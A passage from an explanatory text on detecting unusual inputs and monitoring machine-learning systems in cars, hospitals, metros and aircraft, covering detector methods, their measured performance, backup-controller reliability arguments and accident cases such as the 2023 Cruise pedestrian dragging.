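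Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but d² is about 4 for the first and 80 for the second, because the two features are almost never far from average in opposite directions. The weather stations use the same idea to compare temperature with humidity.

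This distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud of roughly this shape. The nearest-neighbour method avoids that assumption by measuring the distance to the closest training images, or to the k-th closest, but it has to store the features of all the training images and search them for every new input.

Both methods fail if the network's features don't capture what makes an input unusual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used it to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis distance did barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to tell cats from dogs and their features overlapped.

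Choosing better features is difficult without knowing which unusual inputs to expect. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated one set of unusual images from ordinary ones, detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one set could make detection worse on another.

### Disagreement among several models

Developers can train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their answers vary. Suppose five networks give the probability of a pedestrian as 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The average is 0.5, the same as if all five had answered 0.5. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.145 for these answers and would be zero if all five agreed. Agreement on 0.5 suggests that the image is ambiguous, while wide disagreement suggests that the training data did not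 determine the answer for that image.

The method depends on the networks making different guesses about unfamiliar inputs. But they may all have learned the same shortcut from the same data, much as Knight and Leveson's separate programmers made the same mistakes. Li and colleagues list such groups of models among the remedies that do not solve the basic problem.

### Rebuilding the input or estimating its probability

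An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. If it has practised only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector uses the error as its score:

S(x) = ‖x − rebuilt x‖²

Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, cite an earlier system that learned from daytime driving and treated night scenes as unusual. They note that researchers had tested most such methods on simple images, like single handwritten digits. A street contains many objects in changing light, so an autoencoder may rebuild a familiar street poorly. It may also rebuild a strange object well if the object is made up of ordinary edges and colours.

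A detector can use a density model, which estimates how probable each possible input is, but unfamiliar inputs do not always get low probabilities. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kinds of photographs they were trained on.

If a coin lands on heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many sequences with roughly 60 heads that we nearly always see one of those, and 100 heads in a row would rightly make us suspicious. In the same way, a smooth, simple image can have a high probability without being typical of the training data. Flagging inputs to which the model assigns an unusually high probability,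 as well as those with a low one, helps in some cases, but doesn't correct a model that has estimated the probabilities badly.

### A guaranteed false-alarm rate

A conformal test can turn any of these scores into an alarm with a known limit on false alarms. Engineers set aside n familiar inputs that they did not use for training, calculate their scores, and compare each new input with them:

p = (1 + number of set-aside scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (n + 1)

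With 999 set-aside images and a threshold of p ≤ 0.05, the alarm goes off if no more than 49 of them score at least as high as the new image. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top 50 and sets off the alarm is at most 5 per cent.

The guarantee holds however poor the score is, but it covers only false alarms. A random score would satisfy it and detect only 5 per cent of unusual inputs. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration images, and it no longer applies if familiar inputs start to change. Since p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), limiting false alarms to one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration images.

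### How good is a good score?

Researchers usually report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of the pneumonia models. Here it measures how often a detector ranks an unusual input above a familiar one, and random guessing would score 50 per cent.

The other common measure is the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection (FPR@95). Researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags 95 per cent of unusual inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it also flags. Some papers instead use FPR@95 for the share of unusual inputs a detector accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones.

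Neither measure takes account of how rare unusual inputs are. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are unusual, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| | Unusual | Familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 49,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 949,905 |

Only one alarm in 527 is real. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 99 per cent, which most papers would present as excellent.

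For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. In a car, requiring an alarm in several successive frames helps, but errors in successive frames are correlated, which limits the benefit. The risk from the remaining false alarms depends on the response they trigger, since asking a radiologist to look again is much less risky than braking on a motorway.

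### Results on photographs and medical images

For their largest comparison, Zhang and colleagues used networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They mixed 45,000 ordinary test images with several collections of photographs of things outside those classes. Some collections were hard to tell from ImageNet, and others were easier.

In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues tested 24 methods on medical images. They trained separate networks to recognise dividing cells on tissue slides, instruments in gallbladder surgery, and Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. The unusual images included other cancers, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The table compares AUROCs, in per cent, for several methods that both teams tested. The ImageNet results are for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

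| Method | ImageNet, hard | ImageNet, easier | Medical, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76.0 | 85.2 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 48.8 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 57.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 90.2 | 71.6 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer of features | 55.4 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 49.7 | 67.5 | 96.1 |

ASH discards most of the network's weaker internal signals before calculating a score. It did best on photographs but poorly on medical images, while the Mahalanobis method with several layers did the opposite. A hospital that chose its detector from the ImageNet results could end up with one that hardly beats guessing on medical images.

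The 96.1 per cent is less impressive than it looks, partly because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on other images from the same foreign collections. A hospital could not do this for a kind of input it had never seen. The winning method also depended heavily on changes in equipment. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the species, cell type, scanner and laboratory all differed, but did much worse when only the cell type changed. Such a detector may be much better at detecting a new scanner than a new disease.

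Confidence was a poor way to detect unfamiliar surgical images because the network could be more confident about them than about familiar ones. Its average confidence was 79 per cent when it labelled familiar images "grasper", but 94 per cent when it gave the same label to unfamiliar images of robotic instruments operating on pigs' kidneys.

Zhang and colleagues also tested images of familiar objects whose appearance had changed, for example through blurring or a different drawing style. They wanted detectors to accept these images because the objects were still familiar. When the altered images were counted as familiar, AUROC on the hard collections fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, and from 76.0 to 60.8 for the highest class probability.

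Gutbrod and colleagues argue that detecting such changes can be just as important in medicine. The ImageNet results give this argument some support. The classifier was right on 76 per cent of ordinary test images, but on only 54 per cent once the altered ones were included. This means that many of the alarms Zhang and colleagues counted as false were for images the classifier got wrong.

### Strange objects on the road

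In driving, a single unusual object can appear in an otherwise familiar scene, so detectors have to score each part of the image. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes several image collections for testing this, including LostAndFound, RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, and compares its method with earlier ones on five such collections. The method produces a heat map in which red marks the pixels most likely to belong to a strange object.

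The base-rate problem also applies within each image. Suppose a mattress covers 2,000 of an image's 2 million pixels. A detector that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar pixels and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 1,900 pixels of mattress and 99,900 pixels of ordinary street. Developers can reduce the false alarms by ignoring pixels away from the road and discarding isolated ones, but this may also discard a small object far ahead that covers only a few pixels.

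According to *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), existing tests relied mainly on camera images, although automated cars often carry laser scanners and radar too. The STU dataset therefore provides laser-scanner data of unexpected objects on the road. A laser scanner measures distance, so it can detect an object blocking the lane even when no network can identify it. That may be enough information for braking, although a harmless plastic bag can also reflect a laser.

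### Have larger models changed the ranking?

Many image models now learn from far larger collections than ImageNet before developers adapt them to a task. Zhang and colleagues ran early tests on two such models. CLIP was clearly better at detecting the easier unusual images but had mixed results on the hard ones. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, beat an ordinary network of the same design on both.

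*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) built a much harder test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. An earlier project had rechecked 50,000 ImageNet images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators examined these and confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish mislabelled as an electric ray. The team then tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers, and also tested eight models that match images with text.

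The table shows the share of these unusual images that each model's best detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95 per cent of familiar images.

| Model | Unusual images accepted |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, 26 million adjustable numbers | 80.2 per cent |
| DINOv3, 6.7 billion adjustable numbers | 64.4 per cent |
| SigLIP2, given only the names of the 1,000 classes | 71.8 per cent |
| SigLIP2, also given likely names of unusual objects | 51.3 per cent |
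| SigLIP2, also given the correct names of the unusual objects | 6.0 per cent |

A model about 260 times larger therefore still accepted most of the unusual images. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance, which had done badly on ImageNet in the earlier comparison, were now the best method for six of the eight classifiers. But ResNet50 was one of the six, so refinements to the method must explain at least part of this change in ranking.

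The last two rows of the table come from a method that compares each image with the names of familiar and unfamiliar things. The image model accepted 51.3 per cent of the unusual images when a language model supplied likely names, but only 6.0 per cent when the researchers supplied the correct ones. It could therefore distinguish most of these objects from familiar ones once somebody had named them, but this does not help with an object that nobody expected.

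These images are unusually difficult because they had already misled ImageNet's human labellers. EVA02-L, another large model, accepted 65 per cent of them with its best detector, compared with 16.9 per cent of the images in an earlier test called NINCO and 1.2 per cent of a set of plant photographs. A single detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unusual inputs it covers.

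### Is the problem solvable at all?

In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, no algorithm can learn to detect unusual inputs reliably from familiar examples alone. One difficulty is that an unusual input can be identical to a familiar one. For example, a loose sensor can give the same pulse reading of 150 as a working sensor on a sick patient. The best response to that reading depends partly on how often sensors come loose, which a system can't learn from records of working sensors.

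The proof doesn't rule out detection in every practical case. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) notes that some of the conditions may not hold in practice and sets out when detection is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability. The strict definition requires one number of training examples to be enough for every problem the theory covers. If that number may vary from problem to problem, detection becomes learnable in several cases where it was not before. However, an engineer may still not know how many examples are needed for a particular hospital or road.

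Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should aim to discard wrong answers rather than unusual inputs, because a system can be right about an unusual input or wrong about a familiar one. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 images are unusual, and that a network gets 40 per cent of those wrong and 4 per cent of the rest. It makes 200 errors on unusual images and 380 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unusual images would discard the 200 errors along with 300 correct answers, and miss the other 380 errors.

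The objection is strongest when the right answer is among the network's options. In the surgical images, some detectors missed moderate smoke, but the smoke was often away from the instrument and may not have affected the network's answer. When the object belongs to none of the network's classes, every label is wrong, so detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors are the same task.

Several later studies also aim to detect a network's errors rather than unusual inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, and points out that networks misclassify even some of their training examples. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based aircraft landing, treats the unusualness of an input as at best a rough guide to error.

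*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether a network's internal features contain the information it normally relies on. If the network reports a runway's position while the features it usually uses to find runways are absent, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence score is high.

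The new goal doesn't remove the original difficulty. While a system is running, nobody knows which of its answers are wrong, so a monitor still has to infer errors from something it can measure. Developers can tune the monitor on known errors, but these may not resemble the errors that new kinds of input cause.

### Gradual change

A detector that judges one input at a time can miss a small change that affects all of them. Suppose patients' pulses average 90 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 20, and the average then rises to 94. A pulse of 94 is not unusual for any one patient. But the average of n patients normally varies by only 20 ÷ √n, which is 1 beat for 400 patients, so a rise of 4 in their average is very unlikely to be chance. With 25 patients, the normal variation is 4 beats, so the same rise could easily be chance.

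Hospitals and factories often use a running total to detect such changes sooner:

new total = max(0, old total + reading − 90 − 2)

The total tends to stay low while the average is 90, because each reading then subtracts 2 on average. When the average rises to 94, each reading adds 2 on average. If readings are independent and follow a bell curve, an alarm set at a total of 400 will detect the change after about 160 patients on average. If the average stays at 90, the alarm will go off falsely about once in 3,200 patients. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

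A detector that is unreliable on single inputs can still help reveal a change across many. If engineers have set it to flag 5 per cent of familiar inputs, they should expect about 50 alarms per thousand, give or take 7. A count of 120 strongly suggests that something has changed, although it doesn't show which of the 120 inputs are unusual. Monitoring many quantities increases the number of false alarms. Fifty daily tests, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, will produce one false alarm every two days on average.

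Naveed and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because a hospital starts to admit older patients. In label drift, the mix of outputs changes, for example when the share of patients the system flags suddenly rises. In concept drift, the relationship between input and answer changes. If a new infection causes sepsis at a lower temperature, the same readings will mean something different.

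Engineers often monitor a system's inputs and outputs because the correct answers arrive late or not at all. This can flag changes that don't affect accuracy, and it can miss concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to correct answers, if the inputs keep their usual pattern. To detect concept drift, a hospital has to compare the system's predictions with later diagnoses, although an alarm from the system that prompts early treatment also changes those diagnoses.

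## Can dangerous behaviour be caught before it does harm?

A hospital that watches for gradual change may need data from hundreds of patients to detect it, and the system may have harmed some of them by then. Engineers therefore also try to catch individual dangerous decisions. They can search for failures before release. During use, a monitor can check the system and take over, or call a person, when something looks wrong.

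### Looking for failures before release

Adaptive stress testing runs a system in a simulator and uses a program to search for conditions that make it fail. The program controls everything around the system, including sensor noise and other people's movements. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method in 2015 to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft systems that includes ACAS Xu.

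Almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough, so the search program scores each failure by how likely it is:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

Each p is the probability of what happened at one step. A crash that needs a single 1-in-1,000 sensor error scores higher than one that needs three 1-in-50 errors in a row, which have a joint probability of 1 in 125,000. Over many attempts in simulation, where failures hurt nobody, the program uses reinforcement learning to learn which disturbances bring the system closer to failure.

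Searching for the most likely failures does not always find the most useful ones. In 2019 Anthony Corso and colleagues noted that this method tended to find crashes that an automated car could not have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider range of failures. The search still produces a list of failures, not a failure rate, and an empty list may only mean that the search was poor.

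A simulator can easily detect whether two vehicles have collided, but testers often don't know the right answer for a camera image or laser scan. Metamorphic testing lets them test the system without knowing it. They change an input in a way that should not affect the output, then check whether it does.

Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun used this method in 2018 to test the laser-scanner software in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. They added random points to scans, outside the area that the car has to check for obstacles. The extra points should never make the software miss an obstacle that it had detected inside the area, but ten points did so in 27 of 1,000 scenes, and 1,000 points did so in 335. A single scan can contain more than 100,000 points. The method can't detect an error that occurs both with and without the extra points, such as a pedestrian whom the software misses both times.

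Developers can also run a finished system silently, giving it real inputs and recording its decisions without anyone acting on them. Jethro Kwong and colleagues did this with a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants have an obstructed kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The team found differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After they revised the model, its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

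Silent running suits a diagnostic model because a prediction that nobody sees can't affect the patient's condition. It is less informative for driving software, because if the software would have turned left where the driver went straight on, the recording can't show what would have happened after the turn.

### A simple controller in reserve

Naveed and colleagues describe monitoring as testing that continues while a system is in use. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the monitor can also intervene. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple monitor repeatedly checks whether the machine is close to a safety limit. If it is, the monitor hands control to a simple backup controller that engineers have checked thoroughly.

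The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, it may leave the complex controller in charge only if

gap > distance covered before the backup acts + distance the backup needs to stop

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check. The car covers 2 metres in that time and needs another 29.4 metres to stop, braking at 7 m/s², so the monitor must switch when the gap falls to about 31.5 metres. If checking and switching took half a second, it would have to switch at about 43 metres. A slower monitor therefore intervenes more often when the complex controller would have braked in time.

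As with the dose limit on the insulin pump, engineers can prove that this rule works without analysing the complex controller. Measuring the gap is harder. If the monitor gets the measurement from the same network that failed to detect a pedestrian, its calculation will be correct but will use the distance to the wrong object. A separate radar would improve the monitor more than a better formula would.

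### How much can the backup add?

Voting among similar programs is hard to rely on because they tend to fail on the same inputs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that a very simple backup allows a stronger argument for reliability. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code had a much simpler hard-wired backup, and either could shut down the reactor.

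Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A fails on a proportion pA of demands. B is simple enough that it may be perfect, which here means that it will never fail dangerously on any demand, and pB is the probability that it is not perfect. The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and B has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect,

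P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

or at most about 1 in 10 million.

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if A's failure on a particular demand is independent of whether B is imperfect, given the true values of pA and pB. This is much easier to defend than independence between two failures, because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on how difficult the demand is.

The 1-in-10-million figure is an average over engineers' uncertainty about B. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that B is perfect and the system never fails. Otherwise, on the pessimistic assumption, the system fails once in 10,000 demands. Every copy of the system uses the same design for B, so running more copies doesn't average out this uncertainty.

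In practice, assessors have to estimate pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that the channels share:

P(system fails) ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which matches a recommended limit for such claims in Britain's nuclear industry. The bound in the example then rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 99,000, and almost all of it comes from C. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ when pA and pB are both 10⁻³. So making the complex channel ten times more reliable lowers the total by only about 8 per cent. Engineers would do better to re-examine the requirements and sensors that both channels share.

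The two probabilities also need different evidence. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure support a claim of 1 in 10,000 for A. For B, the evidence is mainly a precise specification and a proof that the software meets it, along with tests that reveal no failures. A single failure would disprove the claim of perfection, and engineers would have to replace the channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later relaxed this requirement from perfect to "quasi-perfect".

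In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood adapt the argument to systems that run continuously. If the complex channel misses a deadline once in 1,000 hours and the simple one has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, both miss the same deadline at most once in a million hours on average. Their version covers only timing and assumes that the deadlines are short enough for safety.

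A backup can also cause harm by acting when it shouldn't. The bound above doesn't cover such failures, which Littlewood and Rushby analyse separately. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily mostly just costs money, but it is dangerous for an aircraft to dive when it doesn't need to. On 7 October 2008, false spikes in the angle-of-attack readings got past the filtering software of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. The flight controls pushed the nose down, and more than 100 people were injured.

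### When two systems disagree

For many tasks, nobody can build a simple backup. "Arguing Machines" (Fridman and colleagues, 2017) proposes running a second learned system alongside the first and calling in a person whenever their outputs differ.

The researchers first tried this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Two networks disagreed on 23.3 per cent of them. If a person labelled all of those correctly, the main network's error rate would fall from 25.2 to 10.7 per cent. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen photographs would reduce it only to 19.3 per cent, so disagreement was a useful signal. But both networks gave the same wrong answer on the remaining 10.7 per cent, which was about one in seven of the photographs on which they agreed.

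The second experiment used 420 hours of driving with an early version of Tesla's Autopilot. The researchers trained a network to steer from camera images and added up the differences between its steering and Autopilot's over one second. From this total they could predict with 90.4 per cent accuracy whether, within five seconds, the driver would take over or Autopilot would hand back control.

That accuracy comes from a test with equal numbers of periods before disengagements and periods of ordinary driving. On the road, ordinary driving is much more common. The data included 6,500 disengagements, and the researchers counted a six-second period around each, which makes about 39,000 seconds out of 1.5 million. If the warning was wrong 9.6 per cent of the time in both kinds of period, it would correctly flag about 35,000 seconds and falsely flag about 141,000. Four warnings in five would be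 false, and a driver would get more than five false ones a minute, though many would merge into longer warnings.

The network had also learned to steer from periods when Autopilot was driving, so it may have learned some of Autopilot's mistakes. The two systems would then agree on those mistakes.

Later studies have tried to give more warning. In 2020 Andrea Stocco and colleagues monitored a simulated car with an autoencoder and predicted 77 per cent of its crashes and departures from the road up to six seconds ahead. The same year, Christopher Kuhn and colleagues predicted disengagements of a real test car up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Ruben Grewal, Paolo Tonella and Stocco reported in 2024 that groups of networks detected most failures in a simulator several seconds ahead with no false alarms.

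The 2024 result is the most encouraging, but it comes from simulated driving. A monitor that gives no false alarms in 1,000 uneventful minutes could still, by the 3/n rule, give one every five or six hours. Real roads also have many more harmless surprises than a simulator.

### Handing over to a person

A warning six seconds ahead helps only if the driver can respond in that time. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. The situations were not urgent, so the slowest drivers might have been faster in an emergency. But drivers also need longer to work out what is happening on the road than to take hold of the wheel.

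People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention. When Google let employees use its automated cars on motorways, cameras inside the cars recorded some of them using their phones, and one asleep. The company gave up on designs that relied on a driver to take over. Improving the automation can make this problem worse, because a driver who intervenes once a year gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention than one who intervenes every day.

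In hospitals, the usual problem is too many alarms. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units treated 461 patients in that time, and the monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 89 per cent were false. When so many alarms are false, it is reasonable for a nurse to respond to them slowly.

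Remote assistants don't have to stay alert inside a moving car, but they have a limited view, and the software selects the question they answer. In Austin, a Waymo remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus that the car had already stopped for.

The benefit of calling a person is the product of two success rates. If a monitor flags 80 per cent of a system's errors and people correct 90 per cent of those, together they remove

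0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

of the errors. This can be very valuable for a diagnostic tool that is wrong for one patient in twenty, but it can't turn that tool into one that is wrong for one patient in a million. The calculation also leaves out correct decisions that people change to wrong ones.

### When stopping is not safe

A monitor needs a safer action to switch to. Cars have an advantage because they can usually stop. An investigation published by the driverless-car company Cruise (2024) lists five levels of degraded operation for its cars. With a minor fault, a car finished its shift. With increasingly serious faults, it returned to base under tighter limits, pulled over, or used its secondary driving system to steer out of places such as junctions before stopping. If the main driving system failed completely, the car braked to a halt in its lane, even though a stationary car in a traffic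 lane is itself a hazard.

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to keep flying it. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, making their readings inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The pilots had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. They put the aircraft into a stall, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The automation had correctly detected that it couldn't rely on its sensors, but it handed control to pilots who were less prepared than its designers had assumed.

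In medicine, withholding a decision can also harm the patient. If a sepsis alarm gives no prediction because a patient looks unusual, someone still has to decide whether to give antibiotics. The hospital therefore needs to keep enough staff trained in the old screening method, which is harder to justify when the alarm has worked well for years. An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor can't just switch off, because a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. It can return to a preset rate chosen by a doctor, which is less precise but known to suit that patient. Littlewood and Rushby mention that some pacemakers have a similar fallback, a hardware circuit that takes over from the more complex software.

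### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The published investigation includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which gives these times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

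| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands about 6.5 metres in front of the Cruise car |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It was pulling over, out of traffic, to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition.

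Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the car had been hit. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. But just before impact, the laser scanners that the collision software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, misclassified the impact as a side collision, and selected the response for that case, which was to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.

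The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had no reason to move, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. Two mistakes combined to make the car manoeuvre instead of just stopping. Neither was a broken component, and Exponent found no hardware or software faults that had contributed to the crash.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped again only because a check detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, as her body resisted the car's movement. The check had no information about pedestrians, but it worked because it used a measurement that the failed collision software didn't. It took about four seconds to react, and the car needed three more to stop.

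Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the robotaxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Nobody could have prevented the movement unless the software had been designed to wait for a person. He argues that a car which has recently lost track of a pedestrian after a likely collision should need permission from remote staff before it moves. He also notes that a "minimal risk condition" is just a stable stopped state, which isn't necessarily the state with the lowest risk.

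Exponent and Koopman differ in emphasis on the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it, since people need more than a second to react and the woman landed only 0.78 seconds ahead. It found that the car could have avoided her only if it had commanded the brakes the moment she landed. Koopman replies that the car was already tracking her when the Nissan hit her two seconds earlier, and could have treated that collision as a warning. They agree on the second movement. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

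Waiting is also risky. A stationary car can cause another collision or block an ambulance, and Cruise's cars had already obstructed emergency crews in the city. But dragging someone is far worse. If it is 1,000 times as bad as staying in the lane for another minute, the car should stay put whenever the chance that a person is underneath exceeds about 1 in 1,000. After hitting something that might be a pedestrian, no software should be more than 99.9% sure that nobody is underneath based on a single glimpse of a leg.

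The next day, Cruise showed regulators a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems may have kept some of them from seeing it in the video. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after more kinds of collision.

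## How safe have driverless vehicles and trains been?

California suspended Cruise's permit after one serious crash, but a single crash can't show how often driverless vehicles and trains hurt people. Measuring that requires both the number of injuries and the distance travelled. The longest records come from places where engineers control almost everything the vehicle or train will encounter.

### Driverless metros

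The French city of Lille opened the world's first driverless metro in 1983, according to Fraunhofer, a German research organisation that counts more than sixty such systems. Railway Pro's *Study: driverless metro, the new standard for major cities* reports that fully automated lines now cover over 2,300 km, citing an analysis by the transport operator RATP Dev.

Driverless trains start, stop and open their doors mainly by fixed rules. In Nuremberg, computers on the trains and along the line exchange information with the signal boxes. Cameras and radar cover the platforms, and sensors detect anyone who enters the tunnel. Many newer lines also have platform doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. A train may move only while it has permission for the track ahead, and it brakes if it loses contact with the control system. Stopping is usually safe on a closed line, so most faults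 end in a delay.

BusinessDay reports that UITP, the international association of public transport, considers driverless metros generally safer than conventional ones because fewer safety decisions depend on people. This is an industry body's judgement, and there seems to be no international comparison of injury rates on the two kinds of metro.

Several known accidents happened when control of the environment failed. In 2019 a broken wire kept the direction command from reaching the motors of a driverless train in Yokohama. The train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train that a driver was operating manually hit a driverless one, injuring more than 200 passengers. In 2022 a passenger in Shanghai died after becoming trapped between a driverless train and the platform doors.

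The worst American accident with an automatically controlled metro train happened in Washington in June 2009. A track circuit, which detects whether a section of track is occupied, failed to register a stationary train. The control system treated the section as empty and sent another train into it. The operator on board braked too late, and the collision killed nine people. Washington went back to manual driving for about fifteen years. In 2026 its transit board approved a $913 million plan to run the Red Line without onboard operators, according to OECD's *Washington Metro Approves Full Automation of Red Line Trains Amid Safety Concerns* (2026).

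### Automatic landing

Airliners have made automatic touchdowns with passengers on board since 1965. These landings rely heavily on equipment at the runway, which sends out one radio beam to mark the centre line and another to mark the descent path. The autopilot follows both. Close to the ground, it raises the nose based on the aircraft's height, which a radio altimeter measures by bouncing a signal off the surface.

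British regulators required that automatic landing cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. An aircraft can't stop a few metres above the runway, so those that land in the thickest fog have enough duplicate autopilot channels to finish the landing after one fails. Vehicles and other aircraft can distort the radio beams that guide the landing, so airports must keep them away from the antennas.

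In November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landed automatically in Munich, in weather good enough that the airport was not applying this protection. An aircraft taking off ahead of it disturbed the beam. The autopilot followed the distorted signal, and the 777 ran off the runway. Nobody was hurt.

In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot when one of its radio altimeters falsely showed a height of minus 8 feet. The automatic throttle reduced power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died in the crash.

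Deaths in fully automatic landings appear extremely rare. The rate is hard to calculate because airlines don't routinely publish how many landings are automatic, and pilots still make most landings by hand.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

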